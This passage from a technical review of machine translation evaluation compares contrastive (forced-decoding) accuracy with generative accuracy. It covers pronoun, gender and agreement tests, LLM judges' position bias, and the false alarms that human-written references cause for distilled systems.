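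The main limit of contrastive conditioning is that the tester needs a cue in the source sentence. The tester can easily add "female" to "doctor", but no obvious addition to an English sentence would show whether a German verb agrees with its subject. *Model-based Evaluation of Multilinguality* (Vamvas, 2024) describes how to extend the method to omitted and added content. If a system has left out a phrase, the translation should become more probable when the tester deletes that phrase from the source. In a human evaluation, this method detected omissions about as accurately as a specialised model trained on a large amount of artificial data.

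### Asking a chat model to choose

If a chat model returns no probabilities, a tester can show it both translations and ask which is better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* tried this with 12 models on the English–French pairs that Bawden and colleagues wrote by hand. Four were OpenAI models, and eight were open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Each prompt contained an English sentence with its French translation, and a later English sentence with two numbered French translations.

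The researchers used half of the 200 pronoun items and half of the 200 word-choice items to develop four prompts, and kept the rest for the final test. Three prompts asked for a direct answer and differed only in their general instructions. The fourth told the model to reason in steps, for example by finding the word in the earlier sentence that the pronoun refers to.

A model may prefer whichever translation comes first, so every item appeared twice, with the order reversed. From the accuracy in each order, a₁ and a₂, the researchers calculated

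inconsistency = |a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂)

which is 0 if the order makes no difference and 1 if the model always gives the same number. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, scored 50 percent on the development items for pronouns with the reasoning prompt, with an inconsistency of 0.98. It was answering with the same number almost every time.

Stronger models had the same weakness to a lesser degree. With the longest general instructions, GPT-4o scored 80 percent on the development items for pronouns, with an inconsistency of 0.22. This works out to about 98 percent when the correct translation was in one position and 62 percent when it was in the other. With the reasoning prompt, the inconsistency fell to 0.01. A tester who shows each item in only one order could be measuring mostly the model's preference for one position.

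The next table gives accuracy on the final test in percent. The columns for direct prompts show the lowest and highest scores among the three.

| Model | Pronouns, direct | Pronouns, reasoning | Word choice, direct | Word choice, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88–92 | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 90–95 | 88 | 92–94 | 91 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 88–91 | 84 | 92 | 94 |
| Phi-4 | 89–92 | 87 | 89–91 | 92 |

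The results in this table are weaker than the study's title suggests. Reasoning made GPT-4o better at pronouns and the other three models worse. Word choice scores changed by at most 3 points. With 100 items, the standard error of a score near 90 percent is about 3 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The study presents its best scores as a new state of the art, compared with earlier results of up to 83 percent on pronouns. But most of those earlier results came from translation systems that scored the two French versions separately, without being given both at once. The researchers tested one conventional translation system, NLLB-200, by a third method. They had it write its own translation and counted whichever French version was closer to it as the system's answer, which gave 64 percent on pronouns. They could have run an ordinary contrastive test, because NLLB-200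 can score a supplied translation.

### What a choice measures

A model that answers such a question is given both translations, so it can identify *la* and *le* as the only difference, find the noun that determines the pronoun, and check that noun's gender. A model that is translating has to choose the pronoun without this hint. The probability test is closer to translation because it measures how probable each pronoun is after the same preceding words. It also has no order effects, since the score of one translation doesn't depend on the other.

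The answer to a question also depends on abilities that have little to do with translation, such as understanding the instructions and using the right format. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't interpret it.

The study found some evidence that a model's ability to choose between translations and its ability to write them can change in opposite directions. The models did both tasks on the same sets. Reasoning made GPT-4 worse at choosing between pronouns but raised the BLEU score of its translations from 49 to 53. For Phi-4, accuracy at choosing fell from 90 to 87 percent, while BLEU rose from 43 to 49. These BLEU scores cover all 200 pronoun items and count every word, so they don't show whether the pronouns improved.

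The study recorded no probabilities and therefore doesn't show whether the models' choices agree with them. Eight of the models had open weights, so the researchers could have scored the same 400 items by forced decoding and counted how often the two methods picked the same translation. Tang and Qu's work on grammar pairs gives some reason to expect disagreement, because their three models flagged different sentences when choosing between two versions than when rating each one separately. If the form of the question can change a model's answer, no single prompt is a safe substitute for the probabilities.

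## Does a system that prefers the right translation also produce it?

Users of a translation system see its 1-best translation, not the score it gives a reference translation. The 1-best translation usually differs from both versions in a contrastive pair, so even a sound probability test compares two sentences that the system may never produce.

### Two translations out of many

Suppose a system gives these invented probabilities to three German translations of "that the plan will be approved".

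| Translation | Verb | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dass der Plan verabschiedet wird (reference) | correct | 0.02 |
| dass der Plan verabschiedet werden (contrastive) | wrong | 0.01 |
| dass der Plan genehmigt werden | wrong | 0.20 |

Suppose a system gives the reference a probability of 0.02, the contrastive translation 0.01, and "dass der Plan genehmigt werden" 0.20. It passes the pair because 0.02 is more than 0.01. But if no other translation has a probability above 0.20, it will write "dass der Plan genehmigt werden", which has the agreement error that the pair was meant to detect. A system can also fail the pair and write good German, if it gives the reference 0.01, the contrastive translation 0.02, and its highest probability, 0.20, to the correct "dass der Plan genehmigt wird".

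If a system picks translations at random according to their probabilities, its chance of making an agreement error is the sum of the probabilities of all translations with that error. A contrastive pair compares only one translation with the error and one without it. In the table, the probabilities of the translations with the wrong verb add up to at least 0.21.

Müller and colleagues gave the same warning about their pronoun test. A pass shows only that the reference is more probable than the altered version, not what the system would write. It nearly guarantees the right word only if the system's own translation matches the reference up to that word and no third word is more probable there.

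In practice, a system that prefers *wird* after *verabschiedet* will usually prefer it after *genehmigt* too, because the same noun determines the verb form in both cases. The arithmetic shows that preference and output can differ, but experiments are needed to show how often they do.

### Three failures and what the system wrote

Sennrich printed three agreement pairs that his all-character system failed, along with the system's own translations. The table gives the average negative log-probability per character, so a lower value means a more probable translation.

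| English sentence | Reference | Contrastive | 1-best | What the system wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Swedish league "which is not the same level" | 0.149 | 0.137 | 0.090 | the same kind of error |
| A comedy show "that taught us serious lessons" | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.129 | a different error |
| "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half" | 0.551 | 0.507 | 0.046 | a correct sentence |

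For the league, the system wrote "die nicht die gleiche Stufe sind", using the plural verb *sind* ("are") for a single league. Here the failed pair pointed to a real error, although the contrastive translation contained a different verb.

In the comedy sentence, the system took the noun "show" for a verb and wrote *zeigt* ("shows"), then left out "taught", so the output has no translation of that verb to check for agreement. Sennrich considered it an advantage of contrastive pairs that such unrelated errors don't confound them. That is useful for testing how well a system has learned agreement, but it doesn't tell us how often its translations contain agreement errors.

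For the Lewandowski sentence, the system wrote "Robert Lewandowski hatte in der ersten Hälfte die besten Möglichkeiten", which is correct and puts the subject first. The reference puts the object first, and the system gave that word order an extremely low probability. Multiplying each sentence's average by its length gives the system's own translation roughly a hundred trillion times the probability of the reference. The pair therefore tested the system on a sentence it would practically never write. Vamvas and Sennrich later showed that human-written references can cause false alarms of this kind.

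Sennrich replied that the scores of other translations can also matter. Some translation tools complete a sentence that the translator has begun. If the translator types "Die besten Gelegenheiten", the system has to continue with the right verb, even though it would have begun the sentence differently. For such a tool, contrastive accuracy is close to what the user experiences.

### Searching the output for the right word

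Post and Junczys-Dowmunt measured the gap by turning existing contrastive test sets into generative ones. The procedure has three steps:

1. The system translates the source sentence together with the sentences before it.
2. The tester isolates the translation of the test sentence.
3. A program checks that translation for the right word and the wrong ones, ignoring capital letters. The item counts as correct if the right word is there and no wrong word is.

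ContraPro records the correct pronoun for each item. For test sets without that information, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt compared the reference with the contrastive translation and took the words that differed.

The researchers tested large Transformers on English–German pronouns. The systems differed mainly in where their training documents came from. One source was web pages that exist in both languages. The other was back-translation, in which a program translates original German text into English to serve as the source side. Systems that took documents from only one source still trained on single sentences from the other.

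| System | Contrastive accuracy (%) | Generative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, one sentence at a time | 50.0 | 33.2 |
| The same system, fed several sentences at once | 69.0 | 46.3 |
| Documents from web translations only | 71.6 | 41.9 |
| Documents from both sources | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Documents from back-translation only | 77.9 | 70.5 |

The system with documents from both sources and the one with back-translated documents differ by 1.4 points on the contrastive test and 22.7 on the generative one. A developer relying on contrastive accuracy would have considered them about equally good at pronouns.

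The sentence-level system gained 19 points on the contrastive test just from being given longer input, although it had been trained only on single sentences. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt took this as a warning sign. The system's generative accuracy also rose, by 13 points, so the extra text was of some use. But the 13-point figure is rough, because the system doesn't mark where sentences end in its output, and they had to estimate which part to search.

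The two columns of the table cover different items. The contrastive figures are for all 12,000 items, while the generative ones are only for items with the antecedent in an earlier sentence, which are harder. A breakdown by distance makes it possible to correct for this. On the 2,400 items with the antecedent in the same sentence, the system with documents from both sources wrote the right pronoun 74.3 percent of the time, and the back-translation system 73.2 percent. Averaged over all items, their generative accuracies come to about

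0.2 × 74.3 + 0.8 × 47.7 = 53 percent

0.2 × 73.2 + 0.8 × 70.5 = 71 percent

where 47.7 is the breakdown's figure for the 47.8 in the table. On the same 12,000 items, then, contrastive accuracy is about 24 points higher than generative accuracy for one system and 7 points higher for the other. The choice of items explains only a little of the difference.

The system with documents from both sources has the strong preference for *es*. When the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, the back-translation system scored more evenly across the three pronouns, with 88.8 percent on *es*, 64.7 on *sie* and 58.8 on *er*.

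Post and Junczys-Dowmunt also trained a back-translation system on public data only. It scored 83.4 percent on the contrastive test and 64.3 percent on the generative one, so it was 5.5 points better than their best system at preferring the right pronoun but 6.2 points worse at producing it.

Contrastive accuracy predicts generative accuracy better when the systems are similar. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained ten versions of one English–German document system that differed only in size, from 146 million to 977 million parameters. Contrastive accuracy ranged from 65.2 to 75.8 percent and generative accuracy from 58.4 to 69.4 percent. The two measures ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. In these experiments, the large disagreements between the measures came from differences in training data.

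### Supplying the German up to the pronoun

A contrastive test scores a system differently from ordinary translation and also gives it a human translation of everything before the pronoun. To measure how much this second difference matters, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt kept the generative scoring but forced each system to begin with the reference translation, up to the word before the pronoun, then let it continue on its own. Both conditions use the same items and the same word search, which avoids the mismatch between the columns of the previous table. The figures are percentages of correct pronouns.

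| Training documents | German, system writes everything | German, reference supplied | French, system writes everything | French, reference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web translations only | 41.9 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 72.0 |
| Both sources | 47.8 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| Back-translation only | 70.5 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 |

With the reference supplied, the 22.7-point gap in German disappears, and the system with documents from both sources is slightly ahead. That system can choose the right pronoun after a human translation but often doesn't after its own. The back-translation system does about equally well in both situations. A contrastive test gives every system the human translation, so its scores don't separate the two systems.

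Most of the 24-point jump is probably real and not an artefact of the word search. The search penalises a correct pronoun when the system has chosen a noun of another gender, and supplying the reference removes such cases. If they explained the jump, supplying the reference should also have helped the back-translation system, but that system gained only 0.6 points in German and lost 1.6 in French.

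Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspected that some of the web's translated documents are machine translations. This might explain the jump, though they didn't test it. Programs that translate one sentence at a time mostly write *es* for "it", so a system trained on their output learns to do the same. It also learns correct pronouns from the human German in the back-translated documents. If its own German resembles the machine-translated documents, it may keep writing *es* after its own text but choose the correct pronoun after a human translation.

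Post and Junczys-Dowmunt ran the experiment to explain why the three document systems got nearly the same generative scores on test sets that supply some of the earlier French or Russian even in the generative version. On Bawden's hand-written pronouns, for example, the systems scored 59.0 to 62.5 percent. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspected that supplying the text had made translation too much like scoring, and the control supports this. They concluded that only a test in which the system writes everything itself predicts how it will behave.

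### What a word search gets wrong

Generative scores also have errors, and Post and Junczys-Dowmunt described two kinds. A correct translation may not contain the expected pronoun, for example because it repeats the noun or rephrases the sentence. The score can also give a point to a wrong translation if the expected pronoun appears in it but refers to a different noun. Because of these errors, they considered small differences between systems meaningless, but spot checks convinced them that the large ones were real.

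German capitalization causes another problem, because *Sie* with a capital letter is the formal word for "you". Suppose the right pronoun is *er* and the system writes "Sie wissen, dass er funktioniert" ("You know that it works"). A program that ignores capitals and treats *sie* as a wrong word will reject this correct translation.

Generative scores are less reliable when the test concerns ordinary words, which have more synonyms than pronouns do. On the German–English pairs with ambiguous nouns, the sentence-level system scored 97.0 percent contrastively and 76.6 percent generatively. The document systems had almost the same scores. Some of the 20-point gap may come from real errors, but a system also loses a point for writing "queue" where the reference has "line".

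Generative scores can be very low for forms of address in Russian. The best document system scored 95.0 percent contrastively but only 16.9 percent generatively. The system without context scored 49.9 and 2.6 percent. It has to guess between formal and informal, so it should be right about half the time, yet the search found the expected word in only 2.6 percent of the items. Russian often marks the form of address only in the ending of a verb, so if the system chooses a different verb, the search finds nothing, even when the ending is right. Most of the shortfall from 95 percent must therefore be due to the matching, and 16.9 percent is a poor measure of how often the document system uses the wrong form.

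A related measure scores a system's own translations of ordinary text, so it doesn't need a prepared test set. For *When Does Translation Require Context?*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) wrote programs that tag context-dependent words, such as pronouns and forms of address, in any reference translation. For each type of word, they calculated how well the words in a system's output match the tagged ones. Native speakers checked the tags in eight languages and found at least 88 percent of them correct for every type except omitted words, where the figure ranged from 26 to 78 percent. However, the measure penalises a system for using a synonym of a tagged word.

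### Counting only the wrong words

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) deals with synonyms by not requiring a translation to contain the right word. It tests whether translations from English into eight languages give people the right gender. One part has 1,100 Wikipedia sentences about people in various professions, half of them women and half men. The person's gender is clear only from one of the two preceding sentences. Each item has a correct reference translation and a contrastive one that changes only the gender.

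In one item, a man named Paul overpowers someone, and "The librarian is then run over by a car". The correct Spanish translation has *el bibliotecario* and *atropellado* ("run over"), and the contrastive version has *la bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. Ignoring capitalization, a program lists the words that occur only in the contrastive version, which are *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. It leaves out *la* because the correct version also contains it in *de la biblioteca* ("of the library"). The system's output counts as wrong if it contains either listed word and as correct otherwise.

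Currey and colleagues had two professional translators judge translations of 600 sentences by three commercial systems, then compared their judgments with the program's. The F-score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. In early experiments they also tried the contrastive method, comparing model scores for the two references, and found that it agreed less well with human judgments. They gave no figures for this, so it is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the pronoun results.

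A translation can pass under this rule without containing the right word, as long as it avoids the wrong one. For example, it passes if it leaves out the librarian or uses a feminine synonym.

Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, used the same sentences and counted outputs with neither a right nor a wrong word separately. The table gives their English–German results in percent for a system that translates single sentences and one that also takes the previous English sentence as input.

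| | Contrastive accuracy | Right word, no wrong one | Wrong word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people, no context | 54.2 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 25.8 |
| All people, with context | 69.3 | 45.1 | 27.3 | 27.6 |
| Men, with context | 91.5 | 67.3 | 6.7 | 26.0 |
| Women, with context | 47.1 | 22.9 | 47.8 | 29.3 |

More than a quarter of the outputs contain neither word, so generative accuracy depends heavily on how the tester counts them. The system with context gets 45.1 percent if they count as wrong and 72.7 percent if they count as correct, as they do under Currey's rule. Its contrastive accuracy of 69.3 percent lies between the two. A gap between contrastive and generative accuracy therefore means little unless the tester reports how these outputs were counted.

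Leaving out the outputs that contain neither a right nor a wrong word gives a fairer comparison. Among the rest, the system with context got 91 percent right for men, which matches its contrastive accuracy. For women it got 32 percent right, compared with a contrastive accuracy of 47.1 percent. Similarly, in the pronoun experiments, the system with documents from both sources fell back on *es* when it had to write the German itself. In both cases, contrastive accuracy overstated how often the system writes the less common form.

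### Large language models

Recent tests of language models have found even larger gaps, though not all of the figures are believable. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) ran both tests on nine language models, using pronouns whose antecedent is one to five sentences back. They gave each model the five previous sentences with their human translations. For comparison, they trained a small conventional translation system on TED talks. The table gives results for some of the models, in percent.

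| Model | German, contrastive | German, generative | French, contrastive | French, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation system | 60.4 | 56.2 | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 59.9 | 32.2 | 13.8 | 40.4 |
| ALMA 13B | 58.5 | 35.5 | 9.8 | 34.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 51.4 | 29.6 | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| TowerBase 7B | 50.8 | 28.9 | 88.1 | 36.3 |

In German, TowerInstruct 13B, a language model trained further for translation, nearly tied with the small system on the contrastive test but scored 24 points lower on the generative one. Both tests used the same items, so the choice of items doesn't explain the difference.

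TowerInstruct's contrastive accuracy also hardly depended on the context. When Mohammed and Niculae replaced the earlier sentences with random tokens, contrastive accuracy fell only from 59.9 to 59.2 percent, while generative accuracy fell from 32.2 to 21.8 percent. A tester who saw only the contrastive score with the proper context would not have noticed how little the model was using that context.

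The French contrastive scores can't be measuring pronoun translation. Without context, TowerBase 7B scored 94.5 percent and EuroLLM 9B scored 6.7 percent. The French set has equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, so a model that isn't given the antecedent should score near 50 percent, however strongly it favours one gender. Something in the scoring probably favoured the reference for TowerBase and the altered version for EuroLLM in almost every item, regardless of the pronoun. Differences in token counts or text preparation could cause this.

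The generative scores also need caution, because they can confound pronoun errors with poor translation in general, a problem Sennrich wanted to avoid. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the small system scored 67.0 for its German output, while Llama-2 7B, an older general model, scored only 41.6. Llama-2 wrote the right pronoun in 26.1 percent of the items, but many of its failures may simply be bad translations. TowerInstruct 13B, at 60.9, was closer to the small system in quality, so its low pronoun score is better evidence of a problem with pronouns.

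In *You Are What You Train*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) compare ways of improving a single system, which holds many of these differences constant. They took a conventional English–German translation system with 163 million parameters and trained it further by several methods. They measured contrastive accuracy on ContraPro and generative accuracy on the gender items of ctxPro, the collection built by Wicks and Post. Both sets come from film subtitles, but the items differ, so only the changes in accuracy are comparable.

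| Training method | Contrastive (%) | Generative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Three attention heads trained to attend to the antecedent | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| Extra weight on context-dependent words | 85.1 | 66.2 |
| Five further rounds on context-dependent examples | 84.5 | 68.2 |

Every method in the table improved both scores, so gains on the contrastive test correctly indicated better generated translations. The test was less reliable for identifying the best method. Extra weight on context-dependent words gave the highest contrastive accuracy, while the further rounds of training gave the highest generative accuracy. The best method could differ because the two tests used different items, as well as because they were scored differently.

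Contrastive scoring is still used because some experiments need the probabilities, such as the search for useful attention heads in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. Training one of those heads raised the contrastive accuracy of EuroLLM 1.7B by up to 2.7 points. In the 2025 experiment, the same kind of training raised contrastive accuracy by 3.7 to 5.5 points and generative accuracy by 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the number of heads. If EuroLLM behaves like that system, the accuracy of the pronouns it writes should rise by about three quarters as much as its contrastive accuracy.

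## When does a failed pair point to an error the system does not make?

The all-character system failed Sennrich's pair about Robert Lewandowski but wrote a correct German sentence when it translated freely. The failure is a false alarm, because the test counts an error that the system doesn't make. One example doesn't show how common false alarms are, and tests of ordinary errors can't show this either. Systems do sometimes drop negations, for example, so a failed negation pair could reflect either a real weakness or a fault in the test.

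Vamvas and Sennrich avoided this problem by testing for errors that translation systems almost never make. If a system never makes an error, every failed pair for that error is a false alarm.

### Two implausible errors

The researchers formulated two hypotheses they expected to be false. One was that English–German systems constantly use the vague noun *Ding* ("thing"), as people do in conversation when they can't think of the right word. To test this, they replaced a random noun in each reference with *Ding*. In one altered reference, the Prague stock market "stürzt gegen Ding ins Minus" ("falls into the red towards thing").

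The other hypothesis was that systems overcorrect their grammar. Some prepositions, such as *seit* ("since") and *mitsamt* ("along with"), take the dative case in standard German, but people who want to sound educated sometimes use the genitive. The researchers took reference translations containing any of eight such prepositions and changed the dative to the genitive. For example, in "Ich liebe dich seit dem Tag im Rosengarten" ("I've loved you ever since that day in the rose garden"), they changed "seit dem Tag" to "seit des Tags".

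Both phenomena are rare in training data, and a neural network is not under social pressure to sound educated. Vamvas and Sennrich also reported, without giving counts, that both are very rare in machine translations, whatever the quality of the system. For comparison, they tested two errors that systems are known to make, losing the negative prefix *un-* and omitting a clause.

They trained three large Transformers with 269.7 million parameters each, which differed only in their random starting values, on 42.9 million English–German sentence pairs. Each then served as the teacher for a distilled system with 50.9 million parameters. Distillation lowered overall quality only slightly, with an average BLEU score of 35.7 on the 2019 news test compared with 37.3 for the large systems.

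The table gives average contrastive accuracy in percent. The columns for human references use ordinary pairs, and the other columns use pairs that Vamvas and Sennrich built from the output of commercial translation systems.

| Error | Large, human references | Large, machine references | Distilled, human references | Distilled, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
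| Genitive for dative | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| *un-* deleted | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Clause deleted | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

On human references, the distilled systems failed 5.3 percent of the *Ding* pairs and 8.8 percent of the genitive pairs. The *Ding* failures amount to about 990 false alarms per system, out of 18,647 pairs. Taken at face value, these results suggest that distilled systems sometimes write "thing" for "appointment", about six times as often as large ones. On machine references, the failure rates fell to 1.3 and 0.4 percent, respectively.

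The large systems failed 0.9 percent of the *Ding* pairs and 4.6 percent of the genitive pairs. The rate of false alarms therefore depends on the kind of error, so it would be wrong to subtract these rates from the results for real errors. One likely reason for the difference is that few writers put *Ding* in a news report, but people do write the genitive after these prepositions, so a system may have learned from its training data that both cases are possible.

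### Distance from the system's own translation

Vamvas and Sennrich attributed the false alarms mainly to what they call distributional discrepancy, the gap between the sentences in the test and the sentences the system would write. For each test item i, they compared the system's own translation Ŷᵢ with whichever version in the pair the system scored higher:

discrepancy = (1/n) × Σ [score(Ŷᵢ) − max(score(correctᵢ), score(contrastiveᵢ))]

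The score is the mean log-probability per token, and n is the number of items. An item contributes zero if its preferred version is identical to the system's own translation.

For the large systems, the discrepancy was 1.2 to 1.3 on the four sets with human references and 0.3 to 0.4 on those with machine references. For the distilled systems, it was 2.5 to 2.8 with human references and 0.7 to 1.1 with machine references. A discrepancy of 2.5 means that, on geometric average, the system gives each token of its own translation about 12 times the probability it gives a token of the preferred test sentence, while a discrepancy of 0.7 means about twice the probability.

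A tester can use this measure to choose between two test sets for one system. It is less suitable for comparing systems, because their scores are not on a common scale. It also doesn't predict the number of false alarms. The *Ding* and genitive sets had almost the same discrepancy for the large systems, but the genitive set produced five times as many false alarms.

### The committee and the temple

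One item shows how a fluent human translation can cause a false alarm. The English source sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The table gives the scores from one of the distilled systems.

| German version | Words for "committee" and "appointment" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| System's own translation | *Ausschuss*, *Ernennung* | −0.09 |
| Human reference | *Gremium*, *Personalie* | −3.61 |
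| Human reference with the error | *Gremium*, *Ding* | −2.34 |
| Machine reference | *Ausschuss*, *Ernennung* | −0.09 |
| Machine reference with the error | *Ausschuss*, *Ding* | −1.25 |

With the human reference, the system scored the nonsense version higher and so failed the pair. If both versions have eleven tokens, counting the full stop and the end marker, the system gave the nonsense version roughly a million times the probability of the correct sentence. With the machine reference, from Amazon Translate, the system scored the correct sentence higher by a similar margin.

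*Personalie* is a correct word for an appointment in a German news report, but the system does not expect it. The human pair compares it with a common wrong word, and neither version contains the word the system would write. The item adds 2.25 to the discrepancy with the human reference (−0.09 minus −2.34) and zero with the machine reference.

An unlikely wording earlier in the sentence can also distort the comparison, even when the words being tested are ordinary. Another item has the source "Why did Judah lose its land and temple?" The human translator wrote "Warum verlor Juda sein Land mitsamt dem Tempel?", and the contrastive version ends in the genitive *des Tempels*. The distilled system scored the correct version −2.58 and the wrong one −2.55, so it narrowly failed. Both forms of "the temple" are common German, but *mitsamt* is uncommon, and the system would not have written it here.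 Its own translation uses *und* ("and") followed by the accusative.

Forced decoding compares the system's probabilities for *dem* and *des* after *mitsamt*, even if the system would not have produced *mitsamt* itself. A system's probabilities are most reliable after sentence beginnings like those it saw in training. After an unfamiliar beginning, the probabilities of the right and wrong words can be so close that small accidental differences decide which ranks higher.

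This explains why the distilled systems were affected most. The large systems were trained on the original German side of the training data, much of it written by people, so they had some training in continuing human sentences. The distilled systems were trained only on German generated by their teachers, which is more uniform. Vamvas and Sennrich cite comparisons that found more noise and more linguistic variety in human references than in machine translations.

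The next table shows how many points the large systems were ahead of the distilled ones on eight error types.

| Error | Lead with human references | Lead with machine references |
|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Genitive for dative | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| *un-* deleted | 15.7 | 2.8 |
| *kein* changed to *ein* | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| *nicht* deleted | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Clause deleted | 4.2 | 1.4 |
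| Noun phrase agreement | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.7 | 1.3 |

Pairs built on human references can make distilled systems look worse at negation than they are. On human references, the distilled systems failed 21.7 percent of the pairs with a deleted *un-*, compared with 6.0 percent for the large ones. On machine references, the rates were 6.1 and 3.3 percent. The remaining gap is weak evidence that distillation makes systems drop the prefix more often, because there were only three systems of each kind and the standard deviations were above one point. A developer who relied on the human references could have rejected the small system for an error that it rarely makes.

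### DistilLingEval

Vamvas and Sennrich published their machine-based pairs as DistilLingEval, a variant of LingEval97 with the eight error types in the table above. They had four commercial services (Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator) each translate a quarter of the English sentences, then applied the same editing rules to these translations as to the human references.

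Machine translations contain mistakes, so the researchers needed a check that didn't require reading tens of thousands of sentences. They used the human pair as a guide. For a deleted *un-*, there were three possible outcomes:

- The machine translation contains the same negative word as the human reference, such as *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly"). It counts as correct.
- It contains the word from the human contrastive version, such as *erwartet* ("expected"). The researchers read the sentence. If the machine really was wrong, they kept its translation as the contrastive version and wrote the correct version by hand.
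- It contains neither word. The program drops the item, since it cannot tell whether the translation is right.

The last outcome is common because many sentences have several good translations. The table lists the number of items in each set and the accuracy, in percent, of Facebook's English–German system for the 2019 WMT competition. That system combines several networks and was among the strongest of its time.

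| Error | Items, human references | Items, machine references | 2019 system, human references | 2019 system, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | 18,647 | 18,659 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Genitive for dative | 3,404 | 635 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| *un-* deleted | 408 | 180 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| *kein* changed to *ein* | 554 | 201 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| *nicht* deleted | 2,561 | 888 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
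| Clause deleted | 1,104 | 1,025 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| Noun phrase agreement | 24,055 | 10,595 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 31,978 | 6,701 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

Four fifths of the subject-verb items and of the genitive items disappeared. The loss makes failure rates less precise in small sets. Only 180 items with a deleted *un-* remain, so the distilled systems' failure rate of 6.1 percent amounts to about 11 sentences.

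The items that disappeared may also have been the harder ones. In the temple sentence, DeepL and the distilled system both wrote *und* instead of *mitsamt*, which leaves no dative to change, so the item has no machine version. If commercial systems use a construction only where it is easy, a test built from their output will contain only easy examples of it. Vamvas and Sennrich accept that this probably happens to some degree, but consider it desirable because the test should resemble what a system writes.

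That argument works as long as the tested system avoids the same things as the commercial ones. It is also not entirely clear why accuracy rose, because the machine references differ from the human ones in wording and, for most error types, cover fewer English sentences. The researchers could have separated the two effects by scoring the human versions of only the sentences that survived, but they did not report this. The *Ding* set is the best evidence that wording matters, since it kept nearly all its items and the distilled systems' failure rate still fell from 5.3 to 1.3 percent.

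Machine references could also bias a result because the automatic check keeps a machine translation only if it shares a critical word with the human one. The sentences it keeps could be more like human translations than the average machine output. Vamvas and Sennrich note that a large difference in discrepancy remains, and suggest that human annotators could replace the automatic check.

### What remains when the false alarms are gone

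With machine references, the 2019 system made almost no mistakes except on omitted clauses, where it failed 12.9 percent of the pairs (about 132 of 1,025). Vamvas and Sennrich took this as a sign that strong systems still omit clauses.

The scoring rule might also cause the failure, since averaging over tokens can reward a translation for leaving out an improbable clause. This effect weakens as the text becomes more probable. If every log-probability in the earlier invented example were a fifth as large, the early end marker would need a probability above 29 percent, instead of 0.2 percent, for the shortened sentence to score higher. Machine references are much more probable than human ones, so averaging is a less convincing explanation for the failures that remain. Still, the scores alone don't show how often the system omits a clause in its own translations.

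Even on human references, the system passed 99.7 percent of the noun phrase pairs, slightly above Sennrich's rough estimate of 99.4 percent for the human ceiling on a somewhat different set. On most of the other sets, a few percent of the human pairs made the difference between an apparently fallible system and a nearly perfect one. A test with machine references can hardly rank strong systems on these errors, since most such systems would score close to 100 percent.

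### When unusual wording is the right test

Vamvas and Sennrich still recommend human-written pairs, but for testing how a system copes with text that it would not have written. They give two uses of machine translation in which this matters.

One is a tool that completes a sentence a translator has begun, which Sennrich had already mentioned in defence of the Lewandowski pair. The other is terminology-constrained translation, in which a customer's glossary sets some of the words. A company might insist on *Personalie* for a staffing decision. The system would otherwise choose *Ernennung*, but it now has to get the rest of the sentence right around *Personalie*.

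For a developer of a tool that suggests words as someone types, the 78.3 percent that distilled systems scored on deleted *un-* prefixes is more useful than the 93.9 percent. In that setting, the difference between large and distilled systems is a real difference in robustness. Small systems are tempting for such tools because they respond quickly, but their weakness after unfamiliar beginnings also matters most there. Vamvas and Sennrich cite earlier contrastive tests by Stojanovski and colleagues as evidence that NMT systems lacked this kind of robustness.

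If users will see only the system's own translations, human references are the wrong basis for the pairs. The researchers add that any conclusion about what a model has learned should be supported by evidence from a more natural setting, especially if a study tests many phenomena that are rare in machine output. Three years later, Vamvas included this work in a doctoral thesis, and its summary still recommends building contrastive pairs from machine translations to test for the errors systems make in practice.

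The practice has changed little. The 2026 study *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* still made its new contrastive translations by replacing a word in the reference. It mostly compared a model with slightly altered copies of itself, so false alarms that all the copies share would drop out of the comparison. False alarms may not drop out when comparing a large system with a distilled one.

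### The real faults of distilled systems

The near-perfect scores on machine references show only that distilled systems rarely make these particular errors. Tests on the systems' own output have found other errors. For example, contrastive conditioning showed that these systems are weak on rare word senses.

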